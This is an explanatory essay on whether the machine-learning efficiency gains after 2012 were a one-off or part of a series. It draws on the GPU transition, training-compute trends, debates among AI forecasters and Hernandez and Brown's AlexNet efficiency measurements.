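# Was the machine-learning efficiency gain of around 2012 a one-off or one of a series?

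## Three readings of the 2012 gain and what each predicts

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a program learns a skill from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The program contains a large set of adjustable numbers, called a model, and training changes those numbers step by step until the output is good enough. The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

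Around 2012, machine-learning researchers began to see computing efficiency as worth pursuing, and large gains followed. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that by 2019, it took 44 times less compute to train an image classifier to the standard of AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. How forecasters should treat such gains remains an open question.

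Forecasts of how much less compute training will need usually start from the average pace of past gains, and that average depends on whether it includes the years just after 2012. Wentworth (2023), in *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, bases a claim about the present on a doubling of efficiency about every 16 months since 2012. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) re-examines an estimate that efficiency in language models rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, a period that also starts at the disputed date. If the early gains came from fixing inefficiencies that could only be fixed once, the average rates from both estimates are too high to use as forecasts, but if the field produces gains of that size every few years, a forecast that leaves them out will be too low.

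Ajeya Cotra, who works on forecasting AI, gives a reason for leaving big steps in the trend. In the written discussion *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, she says that past software trends already include steps such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, so extending those trends allows for more such steps. Her argument works only if such steps keep arriving, which the sceptics doubt.

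The answer also matters outside the laboratories. In *The Least Understood Driver of AI* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that when the compute needed for a given capability falls quickly, people with small budgets can soon afford what only a few companies could before. One of his examples is a model good enough to help novices make biological weapons.

### Three quantities that people call efficiency

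Operations per dollar is hardware efficiency, the number of operations that can be done with a given amount of money, time or energy. It rises when chips improve and when programmers get more work out of the same chip.

Operations per result measures algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little training compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If that level varied, the figures would not distinguish a better model from one that needs less compute. Hernandez and Brown observe that gains in operations per dollar and in operations per result multiply. If a dollar buys five times as many operations and a result takes a tenth as many, the result costs a fiftieth as much.

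Willingness to spend is separate from efficiency. A laboratory that multiplies its budget by a hundred will get a better model even if each operation costs the same and does no more than before. The two are easy to confuse, as the board game Go shows. Carl Shulman, in the discussion with Yudkowsky, stresses how enormously DeepMind raised spending on Go software before its program AlphaGo beat a champion. Paul Christiano, in a related exchange with Cotra and Yudkowsky, explains the scope for rapid progress at Go by how little anyone had invested in it until then. Part of the progress therefore came from spending more on a neglected problem. Efficiency and spending can rise at the same time in a field, and a chart of its best results will not show how much each contributed.

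### Slack, and why clearing it works once

Slack is efficiency that existing knowledge would allow but that nobody has yet bothered to obtain. Wentworth describes a case from his student days in another post, *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*. He spent a summer simulating a biochemical oscillator, a set of chemical reactions that rise and fall in a cycle. His program tracked each individual reaction between molecules, and he wrote it in Python, which is quick to write but slow to run. Because the simulation had to run many times, his professor advised him to book time on a supercomputer. Wentworth instead spent three days rewriting the program in C, a faster language, and optimizing it. It ran about a hundred times faster, so an hour on his laptop was enough.

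The hundredfold gain needed no discovery, since C was decades old and every competent programmer knew it was fast. The gain was available because the first version had been written just to get the simulation working. It can't be repeated, because the program is already in C.

Chen (2025), in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, a lecture based partly on MIT teaching material, gives figures for both the size of slack and its limit. A plain Python program takes 21,042 seconds, nearly six hours, to multiply two square tables of numbers, each 4,096 entries wide, because the interpreter has to read and decode each instruction again every time it runs. The same procedure takes 2,387 seconds in Java and 1,156 in C. Reordering the loops in the C program so that it fetches numbers in the order they are stored in memory cuts the time to 178 seconds. This is 118 times faster than the Python version,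 though both do the same arithmetic.

Chen also compares each version with the machine's theoretical peak of 836 billion operations a second. Python reaches about 0.001 per cent of that peak and the reordered C program about 0.09 per cent, so even after a 118-fold gain, a further factor of about a thousand remains. Clearing slack can take many steps over several years, and an outside observer might well mistake those steps for a series of discoveries, but the total gain is limited. For this program on this machine, rearranging the same arithmetic can yield at most a factor of roughly 130,000, measured from the first Python version to the peak.

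Faster code of this kind counts as a gain in operations per dollar, since the procedure still needs as many operations as before. Code can also use more operations per result than it needs. Wentworth's example is a routine in a widely used software library that counted how often an English word and a French word appeared in matching sentences. It searched all the sentences for every possible pair of words. Going through the sentences once and counting only the pairs that occur there cuts some 90 trillion operations to about 10 million. Wentworth concludes that people generally do not already use efficient code, and that the 44-fold gain in image classification is normal compared with such cases.

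For decades, it was sensible for competent programmers to leave large efficiency gains unused. Chen recalls that processors became faster every year until about 2004, so programmers who waited got more speed without working for it, and eminent computer scientists warned against optimising too early. Clock speeds then stopped climbing, and further performance came from extra cores and graphics chips, which help only software that programmers have adapted to them.

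This history also complicates the idea that slack runs out, because each new kind of chip or program creates more of it. Wentworth reports that database programmers spend much of their working time looking for missing speed-ups and always find more. But this is weaker evidence that large gains will continue than it seems, if Byrnes (2026) is right in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He describes a company that uses 60 per cent of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, drops to 40 per cent because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, and gets back to 60 per cent through clever programming. The work is real, and the programmers will remember it as a 50 per cent gain, but it only returns the company to its earlier level of utilisation, now with more chips. Counting both the recovery and the growth in chips therefore counts the same gain twice.

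### The three readings

On the **one-off reading**, the gain after 2012 came from a one-time removal of inefficiencies, and forecasters should exclude it when estimating the later pace. Brian Chau, in *Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning Part 1*, applies this to the low-level code that runs on graphics chips, where engineers can remove a wasteful detour only once. Byrnes similarly argues that such optimisations have a ceiling, because code can use at most a chip's full capacity. He guesses that they might yield a factor of 20 over a "slapdash" first version, and perhaps 3 over a version that people have already worked on for many months. Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, but the gap between his two guesses illustrates the main argument for this reading, which is that most of the apparent progress depends on how careless the starting point was.

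On the **declining-series reading**, the 2012 gain was an early and large one in a series of gains that get smaller. They get smaller because people find the easy savings first, not because a single clean-up separates the early years from the later ones. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, Leiserson and colleagues (2020) expect this pattern for computing in general once chips stop shrinking. They predict that gains from software and algorithms will be substantial but irregular, and will diminish "as specific computations become better explored".

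On the **recurring-series reading**, gains of comparable size keep arriving, perhaps irregularly, with no downward trend. OpenAI offers a mechanism for some kinds of AI research, in which researchers first use a great deal of compute to reach a new capability and then refine the method until it needs little. For example, OpenAI Five beat the world champions at a video game, and three months later a new training run surpassed it with a fifth of the compute. If every new capability starts out inefficient, the field will always have methods to refine, even though progress on any one capability eventually ends. Measurements of a single old capability would then show shrinking gains even while the field as a whole kept improving at the same pace.

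The three readings reflect an older disagreement about how much room for improvement a working field contains. Byrnes describes two schools of thought. The first holds that machine-learning researchers get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow very quickly, leaving aside changes of paradigm. Byrnes leans this way, and cites Christiano's 2018 claim that twenty good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and ordinary software of 2017, could plausibly come near the state of the art in three years, or about sixty person-years of work. The second school expects a large collection of improvements that take many thousands of person-years to find and together increase efficiency by orders of magnitude. A one-off gain fits the first view, while both kinds of series require something closer to the second.

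Evidence from other kinds of computing gives some support to each side. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, reviewed 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and found that about half of all families of algorithms had improved little or not at all, while 14 per cent had improved enough to change how people could use them. Large gains are therefore fairly common, but so are long periods with little improvement. Image classification after 2012 also draws attention because it improved so much, and a case picked for its unusually good years is likely to have more ordinary ones next.

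### Six doublings, three forecasts

To see how the readings differ, suppose efficiency doubles six times in six years, a 64-fold gain. The doublings could follow any of three patterns.

| Reading | Doublings in years 1 to 6 | Total | Forecast for year 7 | Forecast for years 7 to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off | 4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 64-fold | 1.3-fold | 5-fold |
| Declining | 2.5, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 64-fold | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold |
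| Recurring | 3, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 | 64-fold | 8-fold | 64-fold |

The forecasts assume that each pattern continues: a steady 0.4 doublings a year in the one-off case, yearly gains that are each about six-tenths of the one before in the declining case, and a burst every third year in the recurring case. Someone who knew only the start and the end would compute an average of one doubling a year and forecast a twofold gain for year seven, which none of the three patterns gives. Over the following six years, the average is a good forecast in the recurring case and a poor one in the other two.

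The declining series leads to the gloomiest forecast. After a one-off gain, the field would still improve at its underlying steady pace, which may be respectable.

Yearly figures are of limited help in telling the three readings apart. After three years, the gain is 28-fold on the one-off path and 32-fold on the declining path, and measurement error could easily be larger than that difference. The recurring path's figures for the same years are 3, 0, 0, which look more like a one-off gain than the one-off path's own figures do. A forecaster can learn little from a quiet spell after a burst until it has lasted longer than the usual gap between bursts, and that gap is unknown because only one burst is on record.

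A smooth path can also mislead, because a single discovery can produce one. Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that their saving grows with training compute. Byrnes imagines a field that adopts one such improvement and then changes nothing for seven years except to train larger and larger models. A common way of measuring progress would show a further tenfold gain, spread steadily over those years.

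### Pace and effort

Efficiency can improve at a steady yearly pace despite diminishing returns if the number of researchers is growing. Suppose that efficiency doubles every year for four years while the research staff goes from 10 people to 20, 40 and 80. The first doubling takes 10 person-years of work and the fourth takes 80. Returns are diminishing because each doubling takes more work than the one before. If hiring then stops, progress slows. With a staff of 80, the next doubling takes two years if it needs 160 person-years, and the one after that takes four years if it needs 320.

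In the comments on his post, Byrnes says he would be surprised if progress on language models were much faster now than in 2020, when there were more easy improvements left to find. A reader replies that growth in the number of researchers may have made up for this. The two effects could both be real, and a chart of efficiency against calendar time cannot show which is larger. Economists and forecasters therefore also estimate the returns to research effort, written r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

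One-off gains and diminishing returns can occur together. A field may use up its slack in a year or two and then depend on new ideas that become harder to find. In the one-off row of the table, the steady 0.4 doublings a year might come from a staff that grows by half every year. The large first gain would be unrepeatable, and the modest pace after it would depend on continued hiring. A forecaster who fitted one smooth declining curve to all six years would wrongly attribute the drop after year one to rising difficulty and would miss the role of hiring in the later years.

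The year-by-year path of gains is therefore not enough to tell the readings apart. It also helps to know what the later gains consisted of, since an improvement is evidence of old neglect if any competent engineer could have made it in 2012, but not if it depended on a later discovery. The starting point matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues find in their experiments that the measured rate of progress changes with the reference algorithm, so a large gain over a poorly tuned baseline is different evidence from the same gain over a well-tuned one.

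| Observation | One-off | Declining series | Recurring series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly path | One steep stretch, then a lower and fairly level pace | Gains that shrink from year to year, unless growing effort hides it | Bursts of similar size, perhaps with long gaps |
| Pace per unit of research effort | High during the clean-up, then much lower | Falls throughout | No lasting fall |
| Source of later gains | New ideas, since the old neglect is gone | Smaller remnants of old neglect, or harder ideas | New ideas or newly created slack, worth as much as the first gain |
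| State of the baseline | Nobody had seriously tried to speed it up | Partly tuned, with easy savings still open | Well tuned, and large gains came anyway |

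## Neural networks move to graphics chips, 2009 to 2013

A neural network is a model made of layers, each of which combines the numbers from the layer before and passes on the results. Between about 2009 and 2013, researchers moved the training of these networks from general-purpose processors (CPUs) to graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers had developed to draw images for video games. This gain in hardware efficiency was separate from the 44-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency that Hernandez and Brown measured.

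### Why the arithmetic suits the chip

Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. One table holds a layer's adjustable numbers and the other holds the examples the layer is processing. To get one entry in the result, the computer multiplies a row of the first table by a column of the second, number by number, and adds up the products. No entry in the result depends on any other, so a chip with enough arithmetic units can compute many entries at once.

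Multiplying two tables of 4,096 by 4,096, the size in Chen's lecture, gives a result with almost 17 million entries and takes about 137 billion operations. A CPU has a few fast cores, designed for programs in which each step may depend on the last. A GPU has hundreds or thousands of simpler units that apply the same instruction to different numbers, because it was designed to colour the pixels of a screen. Memory is also less of an obstacle, because the calculation uses every number 4,096 times, so a chip that keeps the numbers nearby can spend most of its time on arithmetic.

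During training, the computer runs examples forward through the layers, compares the output with the right answer, and then works backwards to calculate how to adjust each number. Both passes consist mainly of matrix multiplications. Dean (2022) explains in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, needs only a few kinds of operation like this. A chip that specialises in them can therefore perform much better than one that must also run word processors and web browsers.

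### Speed-ups from 2004 to 2013

Researchers had measured the speed advantage of GPUs well before 2012. Dean, who helped to build Google's machine-learning systems, reports that Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung made a neural network run nearly 20 times faster on a GPU in 2004. In 2009, Rajat Raina and colleagues published speed-ups of up to 72.6 times on some algorithms that learn from unlabelled data. They compared the GPU with the best CPU version, so poorly written CPU code should not explain much of the difference. Their comparison does not account for the price of the hardware.

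In 2010, Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland used the speed of graphics cards to set a record in recognising handwritten digits with an old method. They trained large, plain layered networks using a procedure from the 1980s, and added distorted copies of the training images. In 2011, their networks trained on graphics cards also won a contest in recognising traffic signs.

AlexNet drew the whole field's attention to the approach in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained it on about 1.2 million labelled photographs in five to six days, using two graphics cards of the kind sold to video-game players. In that year's ImageNet contest, where programs name the object in a photograph, its error rate was about 15 per cent, against 26 per cent for the best rival. If the earlier speed-ups carried over, a single CPU would have needed between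 eight months and almost two and a half years for the same run. A six-day run makes it practical to correct a mistake and try again, which few researchers would do after waiting two years for a result.

Google took another route in the same year with DistBelief, software that spreads the training of a single network over many ordinary machines. According to Dean, Google researchers used it to train a network a hundred times larger than earlier ones on random frames from YouTube videos. Some of the network's artificial neurons came to respond to human faces or to cats, although the frames had no labels identifying either. The training used 16,000 CPU cores in 1,000 machines for about three days. In 2013, Adam Coates and colleagues at Stanford trained a network of similar size in a few days on three servers with four GPUs each.

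Each GPU in the Stanford run thus replaced more than 1,300 CPU cores, a far higher ratio than Raina's speed-ups would suggest. Coates had newer chips, and a thousand machines lose a lot of time exchanging results, so some of the ratio reflects how badly the job suited Google's cluster. Andrew Ng co-wrote Raina's paper, the paper on the cat network and Coates's paper, so the Google team knew what GPUs could do. They used CPUs anyway, presumably because the company already owned data centres full of them. This is a clear case of slack, since the team knew of a more efficient method that had been published three years earlier.

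### The break in training compute

Researchers used the faster chips to train much bigger networks, rather than to train the same networks for less money. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of more than 120 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. Training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 (uncertainty range 17 to 29) and every 5.7 months after that (range 4 to 9). Growth therefore rose from about 1.5-fold a year to more than fourfold.

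The earlier pace roughly matches Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. For half a century, then, the compute used in leading training runs grew about as fast as chips improved.

The new trend began before AlexNet. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the same research, favours 2010 over 2012 as the starting date because some systems before AlexNet shared its key features. The doubling time is nearly the same with either date.

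Sevilla and colleagues found no jump in training compute at the transition, but a steeper slope that lasted until their data ended in 2022. If every laboratory had switched to GPUs at once and nothing else had changed, compute would have jumped and then returned to its old pace of growth, so the steeper slope suggests that the switch was not the only cause. The data could still hide a jump, because laboratories switched in different years, only 19 systems represent the decades before 2010, and the fitted lines since then leave between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation unexplained. The estimates are also rough. Where a paper gave only the hardware and the training time, Epoch AI often assumed that the GPUs ran at 10 per cent of their capacity, and it often had to guess the type of GPU from the year of publication. Estimates that assume a fixed percentage of capacity can't show whether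 researchers were learning to use their chips better.

The choice of systems and years also affects the estimated doubling time. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez used 15 systems and found a doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018. Alex Lyzhov later found a doubling time of more than two years for 2018 to 2020, because the largest model of 2020 used only 1.5 times as much compute as the largest of 2017. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a group of exceptionally large models that appeared from late 2015. Earlier analysts had too little data to treat that group separately.

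### How much of the break was spending

A rough calculation suggests how much of the growth came from cheaper operations and how much from larger budgets. It assumes that, without the switch to GPUs, operations per dollar would have kept improving as fast as training compute grew before 2010. It also assumes that the switch brought a single gain of between 20-fold, as Oh and Jung found, and 73-fold, Raina's best result.

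| | 2010 to 2013 | 2010 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute at the new pace | 80-fold | 40-million-fold |
| Growth at the old pace | 3-fold | 110-fold |
| Extra growth to explain | 25-fold | 370,000-fold |
| Gain from one switch to GPUs | 20- to 73-fold | 20- to 73-fold |
| Left for spending and other causes | little or nothing | 5,000- to 18,000-fold |

The switch to GPUs alone could account for the whole break in the first three years, but it accounts for only about a quarter to a third of the extra doublings over twelve years. Most of the rest probably came from spending on more chips and longer runs, and some from GPUs improving faster than the old trend. The calculation treats speed as if it were price, so these proportions could change considerably, but no plausible price for a graphics card would close a gap of several thousandfold.

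The large models that began with AlphaGo in late 2015 are consistent with this. They used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other systems of their time, and Sevilla and colleagues suggest that large companies could train them because they had larger budgets. Such growth is easiest from a low base. In his 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Shulman predicted that spending on model size would keep rising, but more slowly than when a model cost less than a million dollars. Epoch AI has since estimated that training compute for the leading models grows by a factor of four to five a year, about the same as the trend after 2010. This continued growth is weak evidence about efficiency, because rising budgets can sustain it for as long as companies are willing to pay.

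### Was the field indifferent to efficiency?

The one-off reading assumes that researchers had ignored efficiency before the change, and there is evidence that they had. Eight years passed between Oh and Jung's result and AlexNet, and Google used 16,000 CPU cores for a job that twelve GPUs could do. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Shulman also says that OpenAI's estimate of a doubling in efficiency every 16 months is probably a little too fast as a guide to later progress. His reason is that in the early data "people weren't optimizing for hardware efficiency much". If he is right, part of the 44-fold gain reflects a wasteful starting point, and later doublings should take longer.

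But many researchers had been working on speed. Dean himself wrote an undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training neural networks with many processors in parallel. In 2006, Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues published a high-performance version of convolutional networks, the type of network AlexNet is. In 2008, Bryan Catanzaro and colleagues used GPUs to train support vector machines, a rival method that draws a boundary between groups of examples. John Langford, then at Yahoo, had released Vowpal Wabbit, a program designed for fast learning, by 2008. By 2012 he and his colleagues could train linear models, which add up weighted inputs, on billions of examples in an hour with a thousand machines.

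Much of this effort went into methods other than neural networks, which had fallen out of favour in the 1990s. Langford worked on linear models and Catanzaro on support vector machines because people used those methods. Few researchers had a reason to speed up a technique that most of their colleagues considered a dead end. The field therefore cared more about efficiency than the claim suggests, but it had neglected neural networks, including their efficiency.

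Dean offers the simpler explanation that computers had been too slow. As a student he hoped that using 64 processors instead of one would let neural networks solve interesting problems. He now estimates that they needed about a million times the computing power of 1990, and he credits Moore's law with supplying it from about 2008. Moore's law cannot have done so alone. Doubling every two years from 1990 to 2008 gives about a 500-fold gain, and even the popular version, doubling every 18 months, gives only about 4,000-fold. The move to GPUs multiplies that gain by 20 to 73. The remaining factor, between 3 and 100 depending on the figures used, has to come from using more machines or running them for longer.

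Slow hardware and neglect both held neural networks back. In 1990 Dean was determined and had a parallel machine in mind, but he needed thousands of times more computing power. Researchers later did not move to GPUs as soon as the chips were fast enough, and Google still trained its network on CPUs in 2012. The distinction matters for forecasts because chips kept improving after 2012, while a program can move from a CPU to a GPU only once.

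### The argument from neglect

In 2021, several researchers debated in writing how suddenly AI would advance, and one of their main disagreements was over the size of past jumps. Paul Christiano, who works on AI safety, argued that large jumps occur mostly where few people have been working, and that they shrink as a field becomes crowded. He described AlexNet as a big win by a group that was small relative to the field. He considered the Transformer a much smaller win and expected later ones to keep shrinking. This is the declining-series reading, with growing competition as the cause.

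Shulman gave a statistical reason for the same expectation. When thousands of people contribute ideas, he argued, their contributions average out, so progress looks fairly smooth even though each idea arrives unpredictably. He described the move of neural networks to GPUs as an unusually favorable stretch of technological development. He thought fields reach a disproportionate number of milestones in such stretches, but still reach most of them elsewhere. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, he added that software rarely makes ten years' worth of measured progress in one year, and does so even more rarely on measures that matter to large markets.

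Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, doubted that competition works so well. He expected that many more ideas on the scale of the Transformer exist, and he was less confident that anyone was being paid to look for them. A large market may not help if most people in it apply known techniques and aim for publishable improvements of a per cent or so. He also found Christiano's position hard to refute, because after any large jump a defender could say that too few people had worked on the problem beforehand.

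The two men argued about this using the example of EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games from only 100,000 frames. By one estimate, MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program, would have needed about four times as many frames to play as well. Yudkowsky at first took the result as a refutation, since DeepMind had put substantial effort into MuZero. Christiano replied that DeepMind had not been aiming to learn from so little play. He guessed that MuZero had doubled efficiency after a fourfold gain the year before, and he found yearly gains of four, two and four times unremarkable on a benchmark that few people had worked on. The result would have surprised him if DeepMind had recently made a comparable effort towards the same goal and failed, in which case he would have given a new project of similar size only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of making big progress.

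That answer makes the argument from neglect testable in principle, if someone records how much effort earlier teams made. The Atari case is weak evidence about training compute because it concerns the number of frames. Christiano thought that researchers would have expected the combination of methods in EfficientZero to need fewer frames but use more computing. A run of four, two and four also does not distinguish a recurring series from a declining one when the benchmark is only a few years old.

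### Does neglect run out?

Christiano argues that gains should shrink as long as neglected areas become rarer or less important. Richard Ngo, who also took part in the debates, asked in an essay whether people will continually pursue all the simple yet powerful changes they could make to AI systems, and put the probability at about 30 per cent. He cited as a precedent the years after *Perceptrons*, a book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, when AI researchers dismissed the potential of neural networks.

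Ngo also pointed out that a delay can make the eventual jump larger. If an idea becomes more valuable as computing power grows, someone who first tries it after the field has overlooked it for ten years benefits from ten years of hardware improvements. The neural networks of 2012 are a good example, since researchers returned to them after two decades of progress in chips. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that this seems to make jumps more likely when researchers are less capable, even though finding fundamental ideas should take understanding. Ngo answered that people can be clever enough to recognise a powerful change and still spend long periods looking in the wrong direction.

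EfficientZero suggests that this still happens close to well-funded laboratories. Beth Barnes called one of its main improvements a "super obvious thing to do" and was puzzled that DeepMind had not tried it, since people had been discussing it in about 2018. Shah guessed that the change might have hurt performance at board games, and that DeepMind wanted one method for everything. A laboratory can have good reasons not to pursue an improvement, which leaves it available to others.

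Christiano accepted that neglected areas keep appearing. He ranked several by how crowded they were, starting with learning Atari games from little play, then language modelling in 2016, computer vision in 2014, language modelling in 2021 and computer vision in 2021. On this view, each subfield starts with easy efficiency gains, which run out as more people join. The average pace across AI then depends on how much of the important work happens in young subfields. Yudkowsky expected new subfields to keep appearing, because there are many problems to which nobody has seriously applied machine learning, as was true of protein folding until DeepMind took it up. Christiano conceded that protein folding was some evidence against his view, though not strong evidence, and replied that large wins become rarer in any industry as it grows.

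Another gain like the switch to GPUs looks less likely than another gain from a new method like EfficientZero. Video-game hardware makers had spent years and a great deal of money developing a chip that happened to suit neural networks, so machine-learning researchers benefited without paying for its development. For that to happen again, another industry would have to build a far better chip for its own purposes without anyone in AI noticing. Companies now design chips specifically for neural networks, which makes such an oversight less likely. There is no similar reason to expect fewer gains from new methods, because nobody knows which ideas researchers have yet to try.

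Evidence from crowded fields would be more conclusive, but people disagree about which fields are crowded. A reader of the discussion between Shulman and Yudkowsky offered the translation company DeepL as a counterexample to Christiano, saying that it had beaten Google with far fewer researchers and far less compute. The same reader then found that published comparisons contradicted one another, and someone else questioned whether Google had much incentive to improve its translations. Christiano said in 2021 that he would be surprised if a new method matched the best existing machine translation with a tenth of the compute, and that within a few years even a fourfold gain from one clever idea would surprise him very much. Yudkowsky replied that nobody was likely to publish the data needed to check this for expensive models.

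## Training to AlexNet's accuracy with less compute, 2012 to 2019

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would publish efficiency data for expensive models, but image classifiers are cheap enough for outsiders to retrain. Hernandez and Brown retrained open-source versions of well-known networks and found that reaching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. Their figures show which networks saved compute, when and how, which helps to distinguish gains from removing existing inefficiencies from gains due to later discoveries.

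### How the measurement works

Hernandez and Brown counted the operations needed to train each network to the same accuracy. The target was 79.1 per cent on ImageNet, where a network is right about a photograph if the correct label is among its five best guesses. AlexNet's designers had reported 83 per cent, but researchers did not all score their networks in the same way, so Hernandez and Brown retrained AlexNet and used the accuracy of their own copy.

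The compute used to train each network is the product of three numbers: the operations needed to process one training image, the 1.28 million images in the training set, and the number of passes through the set before the network matched AlexNet's accuracy. AlexNet needed 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-B0, a network from 2019, needed 4 passes at 0.39 billion operations per image, or 44 times less compute in total.

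The researchers mostly kept the settings that came with the open-source code, but they changed the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the network's adjustable numbers. AlexNet's designers had started with a high rate and cut it to a tenth of its value every 30 passes through the training data. With these abrupt cuts, many of the later networks reached AlexNet's accuracy on the 31st pass, just after the first cut. When the rate fell gradually instead, the later networks often needed only a quarter to a half as much compute, while the researchers kept AlexNet on its original schedule.

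By this count, the compute needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Moore's law would have cut the cost 11-fold over those seven years. Together, the two savings would make an AlexNet-level network nearly 500 times cheaper to train. For comparison, OpenAI, where both researchers worked, gives doubling times of ten months for progress in DNA sequencing and six years for progress in solar energy.

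### Which networks saved compute

Five networks in turn set a new record for the least compute.

| Network | Year | Passes needed | Operations per image (billions) | Saving over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | none |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3-fold |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11-fold |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21-fold |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25-fold |
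| EfficientNet-B0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44-fold |

GoogLeNet needed 2.6 times as many operations per image as AlexNet, but it needed so many fewer passes through the training data that it used less compute overall. ShuffleNet's advantage came mostly from using fewer operations per image, and EfficientNet's mostly from needing fewer passes. The EfficientNet figures came from its designers, who ran an extra experiment with a shorter warm-up phase at the start of training.

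Several well-known networks never held the record for least training compute. VGG-11, from 2014, took 1.4 times as much compute as AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, and ResNet-50, from 2015, took a little under half as much. Their designers wanted to exceed AlexNet's accuracy rather than match it with less compute. SqueezeNet matched AlexNet's accuracy in 2016 with a fiftieth as many parameters, but cut training compute only 3.6-fold.

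### Were the gains front-loaded?

If the gain was a one-off, most of it should have come early. The raw figures show a milder slowdown. Efficiency doubled 2.1 times in the two years to 2014, 2.3 times in the three years to 2017 and 1.1 times in the two years to 2019, so the yearly pace fell from about 1.05 doublings to 0.76 and then 0.53, as we would expect if the gain was one of a series of shrinking gains.

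But the high early figure depends heavily on how long AlexNet's designers trained it. AlexNet reached 78.8 per cent after 62 of its 90 passes and gained the last 0.3 percentage points over the other 28. Hernandez and Brown calculate that if the designers had stopped at pass 62, the total gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. All of that difference falls in the first period, whose rate would drop to 0.8 doublings a year, about the same as the second period's.

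The learning-rate schedule matters even more. GoogLeNet's 8 passes depend on a gradual schedule that Hernandez and Brown applied years after its release. They do not name the networks that had needed 31 passes under the old schedule, but a drop from 31 passes to 8 would fit the two- to fourfold improvement they report. If GoogLeNet was one of those networks, its saving in 2014 was only about 1.1-fold. The table would then list under 2014 a saving that nobody obtained at the time, and almost all the progress would have come later.

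Year by year, the record looks more like a series of bursts. Efficiency rose 4.3-fold by 2014, did not improve in 2015 or 2016, rose nearly fivefold in 2017, and rose 1.2-fold in 2018 and 1.8-fold in 2019. The largest step came five years after AlexNet, which is hard to reconcile with a one-off gain around 2012. Someone judging the trend at the end of 2016, after two years without a new record, might well have concluded that the easy gains were over.

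The burst of 2017 may itself have come from a change of attitude. MobileNet and ShuffleNet were designed to run on phones, and the titles of their papers include the words "efficient" and "extremely efficient". Until then, most researchers had competed on accuracy without regard to compute. If researchers began to pursue efficiency seriously only when they had phones in mind, part of the 2017 gain came from removing waste that had been tolerated since AlexNet. It would also mean that a change of attitude can produce a gain more than once.

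The measurement also starts too late to include what may have been the largest gain. Hernandez and Brown believe that AlexNet greatly reduced the compute needed for its level of accuracy, compared with scaling up an earlier system, but they do not estimate the saving. For comparison, they suggest that enlarging DQN, an Atari-playing program from 2013, until it matched AlphaGo at Go could easily have taken 1,000 or more times as much compute as AlphaGo. If AlexNet's saving was anywhere near that size, it was much larger than any later gain in the table. The series would then decline steeply after its first gain, but because of a breakthrough in 2012 rather than the removal of waste.

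Growing effort could also hide falling returns. Private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and Hernandez and Brown think rising investment probably helped sustain the pace. But start-up funding is a crude measure of how many people worked on image classifiers, so it cannot show how fast any fall in returns was.

Hernandez and Brown also said they would be convinced that progress had slowed if they saw only incremental gains, such as a doubling every five years. That is about 15 per cent a year, compared with 68 per cent at the pace they measured. Efficiency doubled between 2017 and 2019, so by this standard progress had not slowed by the end of their data. Five years is also long enough to avoid mistaking a gap like the one in 2015 and 2016 for a slowdown.

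### Other standards and other tasks

Efficiency improved at a similar pace for a higher level of accuracy. Matching ResNet-50's 92.9 per cent on the same test took a tenth as much compute after four years. Hernandez and Brown put the doubling time at 17 months, although a tenfold gain in exactly four years works out at a little over 14 months.

Progress in machine translation was faster. In 2017, the Transformer matched Seq2Seq, a system from 2014, at translating English into French with 61 times less compute. Training Seq2Seq had taken about 40 billion billion operations. A full training run of the smaller Transformer took 3.3 billion billion, and it matched Seq2Seq about a fifth of the way through. The Transformer also matched GNMT, which was only a year older, with nine times less compute. These results imply that efficiency doubled every six months in the first comparison and every four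 months in the second, but both comparisons end with the same new design, so they are not independent evidence of a fast trend.

In Go, AlphaZero matched its predecessor AlphaGo Zero about a year later with an eighth of the compute. Part of OpenAI Five's fivefold reduction in compute on the video game Dota 2 came from training the second program on the final version of the game from the start. The first program had to keep adapting during its ten-month run because the game's makers changed the rules about every two weeks. Hernandez and Brown caution that the Go and Dota figures each reflect one laboratory's work over a short period, and that a large research community may progress at a different rate.

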